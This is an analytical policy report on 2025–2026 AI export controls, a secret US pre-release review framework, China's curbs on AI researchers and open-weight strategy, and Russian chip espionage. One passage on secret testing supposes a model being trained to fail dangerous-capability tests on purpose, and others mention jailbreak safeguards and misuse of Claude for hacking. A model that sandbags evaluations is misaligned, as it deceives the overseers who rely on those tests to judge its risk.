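On June 26, Lutnick partly reversed the ban. In a second letter, he wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

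He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, in a third letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back online the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only for approved American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

The main technical change was a new classifier to screen requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the classifier alone doesn't explain why the government changed its mind.

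Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, as the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. The Amazon report still took officials by surprise, so a 30-day review is no guarantee against a repeat.

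### Leaks and misuse

The measures of 2025 and 2026 protect against different things.

| Measure | What it covers | Binding on the company | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | sending closed weights abroad | yes | leaks of weights |
| Executive Order 14409 | government testing and early access | no | misuse for hacking |
| Letter of June 12, 2026 | any foreigner's access to two models | yes | misuse for hacking |
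| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | who gets GPT-5.6 first | no known order | misuse for hacking |

The June letter could prevent leaks in two ways. First, it kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although American employees had the same opportunity to copy the models as before. Second, it stopped distillation of both models for 18 days, but Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and Alibaba's copying campaign ran from May through July. The licence requirement did not stop foreign hackers from breaking in to steal the weights.

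*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the order, identifies a further gap. AI companies use new models internally for weeks or months before announcing them, and the institute estimates that these models are about two months ahead of anything public. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so if Anthropic finished training a successor in late June, as some reports suggested, its foreign employees could have used that model without a licence.

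The institute wants companies to show the government every model that beats their previous best, or at least report its test results regularly. This would help more against misuse than against theft. An agency that knows about a secret model can prepare for an attack by someone who has stolen it, but preventing the theft still depends on the company's own security.

The framework could even create new opportunities for leaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework may gather sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, which would then become a target. The executive order requires precautions against hackers and disloyal insiders. These precautions need to cover more if officials run their own copy of a model instead of sending questions to one on the company's servers, because a copy gives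 spies another place to look for the weights.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it first released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to making such limits the norm. The models went on general sale in July. The government isn't known to have sent OpenAI a formal order, though OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive one.

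Critics from different political camps concluded that the government was in effect licensing AI models without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a de facto licensing regime and treated the restrictions on both companies as proof. The Center for American Progress described the framework as "'voluntary' in name only". In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. The report relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

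The clearest evidence came in July, when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's path. A developer who hears this from the official in charge of export licences would reasonably treat the framework as compulsory.

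For American companies with closed frontier models, the system works much like licensing, but it lacks features of a proper licensing system such as published standards, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The legal basis is doubtful, so a developer might defy the government and win in court, but it would lose customers every day that its newest model was offline while it waited for a judge.

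Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism. The company repeated on June 12 that it wanted this done by statute, through a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress will have to write the rules if the government wants to switch models on and off. Kessler told the July hearing that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

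### The secret framework

The administration completed the framework around its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. The group also wanted to know which organisations were trusted partners and what legal authority the government relied on.

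On October 30 the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index of 30 records, totaling 60 pages. For the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, the government claimed exemptions covering classified information, matters that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

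Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose and stay under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks most worry American officials. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify. China would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or whether a company can challenge the result, but a start-up needs this information before it builds a model. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that it was still unknown in October, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments.

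### The NSA as examiner and customer

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't say what kind of access. DiMolfetta points out that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running it on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks.

Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was experimenting with a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The hacking skill that puts a model over the NSA's threshold also makes it more useful to the agency. A month of early access would give the agency time to find flaws in American software and foreign networks before anyone else can use the model. The public can't see how it divides its time between the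 two.

The June order, which was meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreign intelligence services, also cut off parts of the NSA from the model during the dispute.

"All the models" also can't include every model that matters. The White House told developers in August that open-weight models would stay outside the testing programme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The NSA can download those without permission, but it can review them before release only if their developers cooperate, and Chinese companies have no reason to do so.

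### Allies who depend on American models

The letter made no exception for allies. British users lost access along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper by two University of Surrey researchers, says that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. It concludes that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the United States can now take it away within days.

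The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware anywhere. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither model can have been created in response to the order, since nobody trains and prepares a model in two days, although Lawfare presents both as the market's reply. The order did make Z.ai's sales pitch more persuasive.

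Few allies could replace American models with their own. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The Surrey researchers therefore recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing centres and open-weight models that a country runs itself. A guarantee would have to bind Washington more firmly than Lutnick's June 26 letter did. No government can switch off an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, but the best ones are Chinese, and some allies may not want them in sensitive systems.

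They are also weaker at this work. In July the British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In 41 tests on flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, it never took full control, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average. A defender who used Kimi K3 to check a network would probably miss weaknesses that an attacker with a leading American model could find.

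The immediate danger from losing access is smaller than this suggests. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, that can be fixed without a frontier model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the argument over access is distracting governments from fixing them.

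## China's secrecy about its own AI researchers and companies

Chinese AI companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the Chinese government restricts foreign travel by the people who build them. In 2026 the government also made Meta give up a start-up with Chinese founders and discussed keeping future models inside the country. Publishing weights only partly conflicts with these restrictions, because weights contain little of the know-how for building the next model, while researchers who move abroad take that know-how with them.

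### Travel restrictions

In early 2025 Chinese officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Timsina (2025) reports in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* that officials feared travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the Americans would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. Canada had set a precedent in 2018 by arresting the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at American request. People who did travel had to give detailed accounts of their contacts when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. The instructions were warnings rather than a formal ban, and GZERO Media (2025) reports that they came from officials in Beijing,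 Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based.

That March, The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the same practice spreading to other companies, but dates its start at DeepSeek to 2026.

ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg article that relies on unnamed people, reports that by May 2026 top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not have to wait for permission. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, and the change extended this treatment to private employees.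 Officials reportedly chose founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer.

In September Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips abroad. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) notes that it's unclear whether this applies to every restricted person's family. An executive on a business trip is less likely to stay abroad if their family is still in China, which may be the rule's purpose.

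One public measure is a State Council regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026. It allows exit bans on citizens who break rules on technology exports and imports and may endanger China's industrial or technological security. People who commit illegal acts abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who thinks the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn their scope only from actual cases. According to the Thai site RYT9 (2026), the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the regulation also applies to Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

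The regulation deals with people who have broken a rule or are under investigation, but the approvals Bloomberg describes apply to people who have done nothing wrong, so the published text doesn't confirm the press reports. The restrictions probably do exist, because three news organisations with their own sources have described similar ones over 18 months. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the restrictions cover.

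The restrictions can hurt China's own AI industry. Bloomberg points out that engineers with global ambitions may decide to leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. The restrictions also work against the talent programmes that tempted Linwei Ding, because a Chinese researcher in California may hesitate to take a job in Shanghai if they might not be free to leave again. A scholar quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects founders and elite researchers to keep finding ways to move, while students and mid-career engineers move less. He says that tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and never write down, stops moving.

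### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can browse the internet and write reports for its user. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for about $2 billion.

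China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". But by June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again and would delete some users' data from the months under Meta. By September its founders were back in control, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion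 Deal* (2026) describes its ownership as unsettled and mentions the Chinese company Tencent as a possible largest shareholder.

Beijing could cancel Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singaporean company, partly because it had leverage over both companies. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus.

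The order can't have recovered much know-how, because Meta had more than five months to learn how Manus worked. It also had little model technology to protect, since Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude. The order was probably meant mainly to discourage other founders from moving a company abroad and selling it to Americans. Consistent with that reading, China tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data in June, and it has also investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters article. The investigations are known only from unnamed sources.

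### Controls on technology

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while President Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, the commerce and science ministries added to the catalogue technology that recommends content to individual users by analysing their data. The entry didn't name TikTok, but it gave Beijing a veto over any sale of the app's recommendation algorithm. In September 2025 a Chinese official said China and the United States had reached a consensus that included licensing the algorithm. The same 2020 update restricted some voice-recognition technology.

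Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials were considering similar limits on advanced AI models. Three unnamed people said the commerce ministry had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's best models. Two of them said the limits could cover both closed and open-weight models and might apply only to future ones. Only one source said that officials had discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, and that they might restrict who can fund AI start-ups.

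Chinese companies have also been careless with information that Beijing would want to protect. After Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' requests to Claude, China's internet regulator began checking both companies, according to a Gizmodo report cited by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

The evidence for these controls varies a good deal.

| Measure | Date | Evidence |
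| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to avoid the United States | early 2025 | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
| Passports held at DeepSeek | March 2025 | The Information, unnamed sources |
| Approval for trips by private AI staff | May 2026 | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| Approval for some of their relatives | September 2026 | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | in force September 2026 | published regulation |
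| Order to undo the sale of Manus | April 2026 | official decision, which both companies carried out |
| Licences for exporting recommendation algorithms | since August 2020 | published catalogue |
| Talks on limiting foreign access to models | June and July 2026 | Reuters, unnamed sources |

### The laws on intelligence and secrecy

Three national laws give the security services much of their power over companies and their staff. The best known is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

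Scholars and lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on China's security services, wrote in Lawfare in 2017 that the law created new duties for companies to help the state collect intelligence. Lawyers for Huawei countered that it doesn't empower the state to make a manufacturer plant spying tools in its equipment, and that Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, who taught Chinese law at George Washington University, objected in 2019 that such an opinion matters little where the law doesn't effectively restrain the government. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that the wording of Article 7 gets too much attention, because the authorities don't depend on it to get what they want from companies.

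Clarke's objection is the most useful for judging the risk from an AI company. If the MSS asked Alibaba for the answers it had collected from Claude, or for its foreign customers' questions, the company could hardly expect a Chinese court to protect it if it refused. This doesn't show that the MSS has made such a request, and if it had, Article 7 would require the company to keep the request secret.

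The other two laws deal more with keeping secrets than collecting them. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to the theft of any documents or data related to "national security and interests". It also lets security officers inspect the electronic devices of people and organisations. Article 33 lets the MSS stop a citizen from leaving China for a set period if the departure might endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. The citizen doesn't have to be suspected of a crime, so this article is probably the clearest legal basis for the travel restrictions Bloomberg reported.

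The American government's counterintelligence centre warned companies in June 2023 that Chinese authorities could treat ordinary business documents as relevant to national security under the revised law. Chinese officials replied that companies which obeyed the law had nothing to fear. This offers companies little reassurance, because they and their lawyers can't tell in advance which data are related to national interests.

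China's revised State Secrets Law, which took effect in May 2024, requires people in posts with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and restricts their travel and next job for a time after they leave. State bodies must also protect "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. It's unclear how far the law covers private AI developers. It clearly applies to those that do classified work for the military, but an engineer who trains a commercial chatbot seems to fall outside it unless officials decide that some of the company's methods are state secrets. They can do so because the law covers science and technology.

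### The Ministry of State Security in public

For most of its history the MSS avoided publicity. In the summer of 2023 it opened an account on the social network WeChat and used its first post to call on the whole of society to help catch spies. It has since posted frequent warnings about foreign intelligence services. It also runs a telephone hotline, and a particularly valuable tip can earn more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

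In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the internet regulator's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the article lists six major risks, starting with the use of AI to spread political rumours and threaten the country's political system. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that some countries could now find large numbers of software flaws and automate complicated attacks on China's critical infrastructure.

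Chen didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China. But he had reason to worry, since the NSA was reportedly using a version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Two of Reuters' sources had already said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Western governments issued much the same warning about AI and hacking in June, so Chen's fear isn't just propaganda. His article left out China's own hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, so the group may have had no connection to the MSS.

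China has accused American agencies of many specific operations. In December 2024 its computer emergency centre said American intelligence had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees wanted for hacking the Asian Winter Games. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, after first exploiting flaws in employees' foreign-made phones. The ministry has also publicised cases of officials whom it says the CIA recruited in Italy and Japan.

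Outsiders can't verify most of these accusations because China has published only part of the evidence. But there is good evidence that the United States spies on Chinese technology companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters, and the CIA released recruitment videos in Chinese in 2025. None of the cases above involves a frontier AI developer. Because Chinese developers have already published the weights of so many models, the most valuable targets for American spies would be unreleased models, training methods and details of the companies' chip supply.

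### Why Chinese companies publish weights

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), begins with two shocks to China's AI developers in late 2022. The United States restricted their supply of chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Publishing weights helped the companies with both problems, because it won users quickly and required less computing power.

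Z.ai is a good example of the commercial reason for releasing open models. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after DeepSeek became famous by giving R1 away. Li Zixuan, one of Z.ai's directors, said that a company can win attention with an open model and then earn money from paid services. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) also cites his view that Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there don't trust a service run by a Chinese company. They can run a downloaded model on their own computers without sending data to China.

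Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points out that American internet companies used to do something similar. Google, for example, gave away email and earned money from the attention it attracted.

Open publication also helps companies recruit talent. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work and that openness makes a company more attractive to them. He thought the team and its accumulated knowledge protected DeepSeek better than closed models would. If he is right, a government that wants to protect DeepSeek's advantage has more reason to restrict the company's staff than its model weights.

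The third reason is a shortage of computing power. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much as the United States. In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI, against less than $40 billion for the four biggest in China. A company that publishes its weights doesn't have to buy chips to serve every user, and outside developers improve the model at their own expense. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the model. They need the help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

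The Chinese state has its own reasons for supporting open models. A Chinese bank or military unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models also help spread AI through China's factories, which then produce specialised data that American developers can't easily get.

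These reasons matter more for some companies than for others. ByteDance, which owns some of China's most popular apps, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but has held back Qwen 3 Max, and Chinese media described a dispute in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted the revenue. A company's need for users and attention seems to explain these differences better than Beijing's policy does. If policy were the main cause, the largest companies would presumably be at least as open as the start-ups.

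### The claim of a dependence strategy

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on November 20 that calls open-weight distribution a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The headline of the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes China as trying to get American companies "addicted". The committees had spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the programming tool Cursor.

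The committees' foreword cites the State Council's aim for Chinese open-source AI to gain "international influence", and writing by researchers at one state academy about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also cites the state funds and subsidised computing that help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the committees treat as a sign that China is starting to collect its profits.

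This shows that Beijing supports open models and hopes to gain influence from them. It's weaker evidence that the state planned the strategy from the start. Researchers at a state academy don't necessarily speak for the government, and a company that attracts users with a free product and later charges the largest ones is following an ordinary business plan. China's 2021 five-year plan already supported open-source software in general terms. But by Li's account, Z.ai changed its policy because of DeepSeek's success, not because of an order from Beijing.

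The joint report also compares the models to Huawei equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The comparison works for the difficulty of switching, since the committees expect that replacing a model can take months. It works less well for control, because Beijing can't cut off a downloaded model as Washington cut off Claude Fable 5. Users depend on the developer for future versions, but a company that loses access to those can keep using the old one while it looks for another supplier.

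The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects widespread use of Chinese models to give the Communist Party leverage and create openings for Chinese spies "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This argument seems stronger than one that depends on a deliberate plan. It fits the committees' own finding that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees want an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts.

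Chinese officials describe the same policy as generosity. Chen's article calls AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up, and criticises foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that promises them help with AI. Some Chinese scholars are franker about what China gets in return. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and approvingly calls this "using technology to carry rules". Hoping for influence isn't quite the same as planning to make other countries dependent, but outsiders could find it hard to tell which China is doing.

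### Signs that the best models may close

Chinese legal experts have begun to discuss which AI models should not be freely published or exported. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic models would only have to register them. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. The most sensitive models would generally remain unpublished, or open only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of dangerous abilities that would bar a model from publication, including helping people make biological or chemical weapons and finding weaknesses in computer systems.

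By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public, which suggests that the idea has some official support. But Cheung and Wang wrote in August that it had not yet become law, and in November the House committees still said only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restricting foreign access.

Chinese companies have nevertheless kept publishing model weights since the talks. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, about three weeks after Reuters reported on the talks and a day ahead of schedule. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Under Huang's list, that model would presumably not have been published. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing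 weights does little harm to China, because few users have enough computing power to threaten it and the Americans, who do, already have better models.

The engineer's argument would no longer hold if a Chinese company built a better model than any in the United States. The Chinese government would then have a much stronger reason to keep the weights secret, and the company would have less need to give them away to find customers.

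## Russia's collection of foreign technology and fear of losing its own

Sanctions over the war in Ukraine have cut Russia off from most legal supplies of Western chips and factory equipment, so its intelligence services and private middlemen look for other ways to get them. In one of the best-documented cases, a Russian engineer shared files from two Dutch companies and received a three-year sentence in 2025. Very little public evidence shows Russia targeting AI companies. Russia also imprisons its own scientists for treason, and a leaked document suggests that its security service regards China, Russia's most important partner, as an enemy that wants Russian technology.

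### The engineer at ASML and NXP

Under Dutch privacy rules, the courts call the engineer German A. In 2015 he joined Mapper, a start-up in Delft that used electron beams to write chip patterns. According to the Dutch newspaper NRC, Mapper had taken money from the Russian investor Rusnano and built a factory in Moscow in return. Computable's *ASML opnieuw dupe van bedrijfsspionage* (2024) reports that the factory kept running after Mapper went bankrupt in 2018. Russia had therefore acquired some chip-making capacity legally through investment before A. stole anything.

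The Pentagon pressed the Dutch government to keep Mapper's technology from Russia and China, and ASML bought Mapper's patents and hired more than 100 of its engineers, including A. He operated machines at ASML and tried to broaden his role, with little success. ASML let his contract end after 2021, and he then worked for the chipmaker NXP in Nijmegen and for Delft University of Technology.

On December 16 and 17, 2020, A. downloaded documents that he didn't need for his job. ASML's monitoring system logged the downloads but raised no alarm. Google's logs similarly recorded Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months before anyone looked. Dutch police arrested A. in August 2024 after a report from the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. By NRC's account, the companies' lawyers heard about the suspicion only in October. WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025)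 reports instead that the companies discovered the breach themselves and alerted the authorities. NRC's account has specific dates and seems more likely to be right. If it is, the AIVD caught A. after both companies had missed him.

The Rotterdam District Court sentenced A. to three years on July 10, 2025, one year less than prosecutors had asked for, for breaking EU sanctions and hacking his employers' computers. Several of the most striking claims about him were never proved.

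| Claim | Made by | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He sent chip-making files to a person in Russia through Signal, Telegram and Google Drive | prosecutors | proved |
| He carried similar files to Russia on USB sticks | prosecutors | acquitted |
| He helped to set up a production line | prosecutors | acquitted, because he sent a proposal but never did the work |
| He received €40,000 in cash | prosecutors | not proved |
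| He was in contact with an officer of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service | AIVD | no court finding reported |
| He sold the files to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service | press reports | not proved |

The AIVD's statement about the SVR came up at a hearing in February 2025, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML worker arrested last year had links to Russian agency AVR* (2025). The claim about the FSB comes from earlier press coverage cited by Lyons (2025). If a Russian service was involved, the SVR is the better candidate, because the AIVD named it in court and collecting foreign technology is part of its job. AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025) attributes the reduced sentence to the lack of proof that anyone had paid A. He admitted having the documents but said they were for his own use. Reports from the week of the verdict don't mention an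 appeal.

Charging A. under the sanctions made the case easier to win. Prosecutors had to show that he gave technical assistance to someone in Russia or for use there, but not that he meant to benefit the Russian government, the kind of proof that was missing in Ding's case. A lawyer quoted by WorldECR knew of no earlier Dutch prosecution for exporting technical assistance digitally.

A proven link to an intelligence service doesn't necessarily bring a longer sentence. In 2022 a Munich court convicted Ilnur N., a Russian research assistant at the University of Augsburg, of espionage. Prosecutors said the SVR had recruited him in 2019, and he passed on information about European rockets. He received a one-year suspended sentence (JURIST, *German court sentences Russian researcher for spying on European space project*, 2022).

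China is also interested in these Dutch companies. NRC reported in 2023 that hackers affiliated with China had been inside NXP's network for years. Such long access to a whole network could yield far more than one machine operator could copy.

### What the files can and cannot do for Russia

Russia needs chips for missiles and drones but barely has a chip industry. The files A. sent covered chipmaking equipment and the detailed steps for setting up several processes. Investigators also found 105 documents from ASML and 88 from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC on his devices. Specialists told NRC that the material was fairly generic and widespread in the industry, although the companies had marked it confidential. It contained no blueprints for a chip machine or a factory.

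The court rejected this objection. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's note on the judgment, quotes the judges as calling the age of the files irrelevant because old information can be very valuable to a country that knows much less. Their reasoning is sound, though in AI a stolen training method is usually worth most to a rival that has nearly caught up.

A.'s former wife said that in late 2023 he was in contact with Russian scientists about a factory for 28-nanometre chips. Leading manufacturers started mass-producing such chips around 2011. They are good enough for most weapons, but Nvidia's AI chips use manufacturing processes several generations newer. Even a perfectly working factory would have done little to help Russia train frontier models.

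It's also hard to get a chip factory working from documents alone. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and an error in any of them can ruin it. If there are 500 steps and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 61 percent of the chips will work. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, fewer than one chip in 100 will work. Instructions can help engineers reach 99 percent sooner, but reaching 99.9 percent takes well-maintained machines, pure materials and a lot of practice.

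Russia would still have to obtain the machines. In May 2022 A. asked for a quote on a second-hand oven that deposits thin layers on chips. He first wanted it sent to Germany, then changed the address to Israel, and it was never delivered. The files may have been most useful for showing which machines to buy, since a buyer who has to work through middlemen can't easily ask the manufacturer.

### Chips and machines through third countries

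Buying finished chips is usually simpler for Russia than making them. In a typical scheme, a trading company in a country that doesn't enforce the sanctions orders goods from a European or American supplier as if for itself, then forwards them to Russia. The supplier may not know where the goods end up.

European courts have punished several people for supplying technology to Russia. In May 2025 an appeal court in The Hague sentenced the manager of a company to 18 months for sending electronics with military uses to Russia, mainly through the Maldives, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*. In 2024 a German court sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months for supplying electronic components to Russian firms linked to arms production, according to ABC News' *A German court convicts a businessman of delivering components with military use*. Another German court jailed two brothers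 in August 2026 after they pleaded guilty to exporting machinery, according to Duane Morris' *Germany* (2026). In May 2026 Swedish police arrested two people over a company in Turkey that had shipped machine tools to Russia dozens of times.

The trade is large compared with these cases. Bloomberg reported in January 2024, using Russian customs data, that Russia had imported more than $1 billion of advanced American and European chips in 2023. China is an even more important source for some weapons. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service says that by early 2025 Chinese parts made up 80 percent of the electronics in Russian drones. Neither figure shows how many of the chips reaching Russia are suitable for training AI, and these could be a small fraction of the total.

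Russia's V2U attack drone shows how far the country can get without such chips. The drone reportedly uses AI to select its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Chinese minicomputer, Chinese motors and range finders, and some American and Japanese components (Ratzan, 2025, *China-Russia-Ukraine*). Software that recognises a vehicle in a camera image can run on a small computer, and its developers can start from published models, so they don't need to steal the weights of a model like Claude.

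### Little evidence on AI companies

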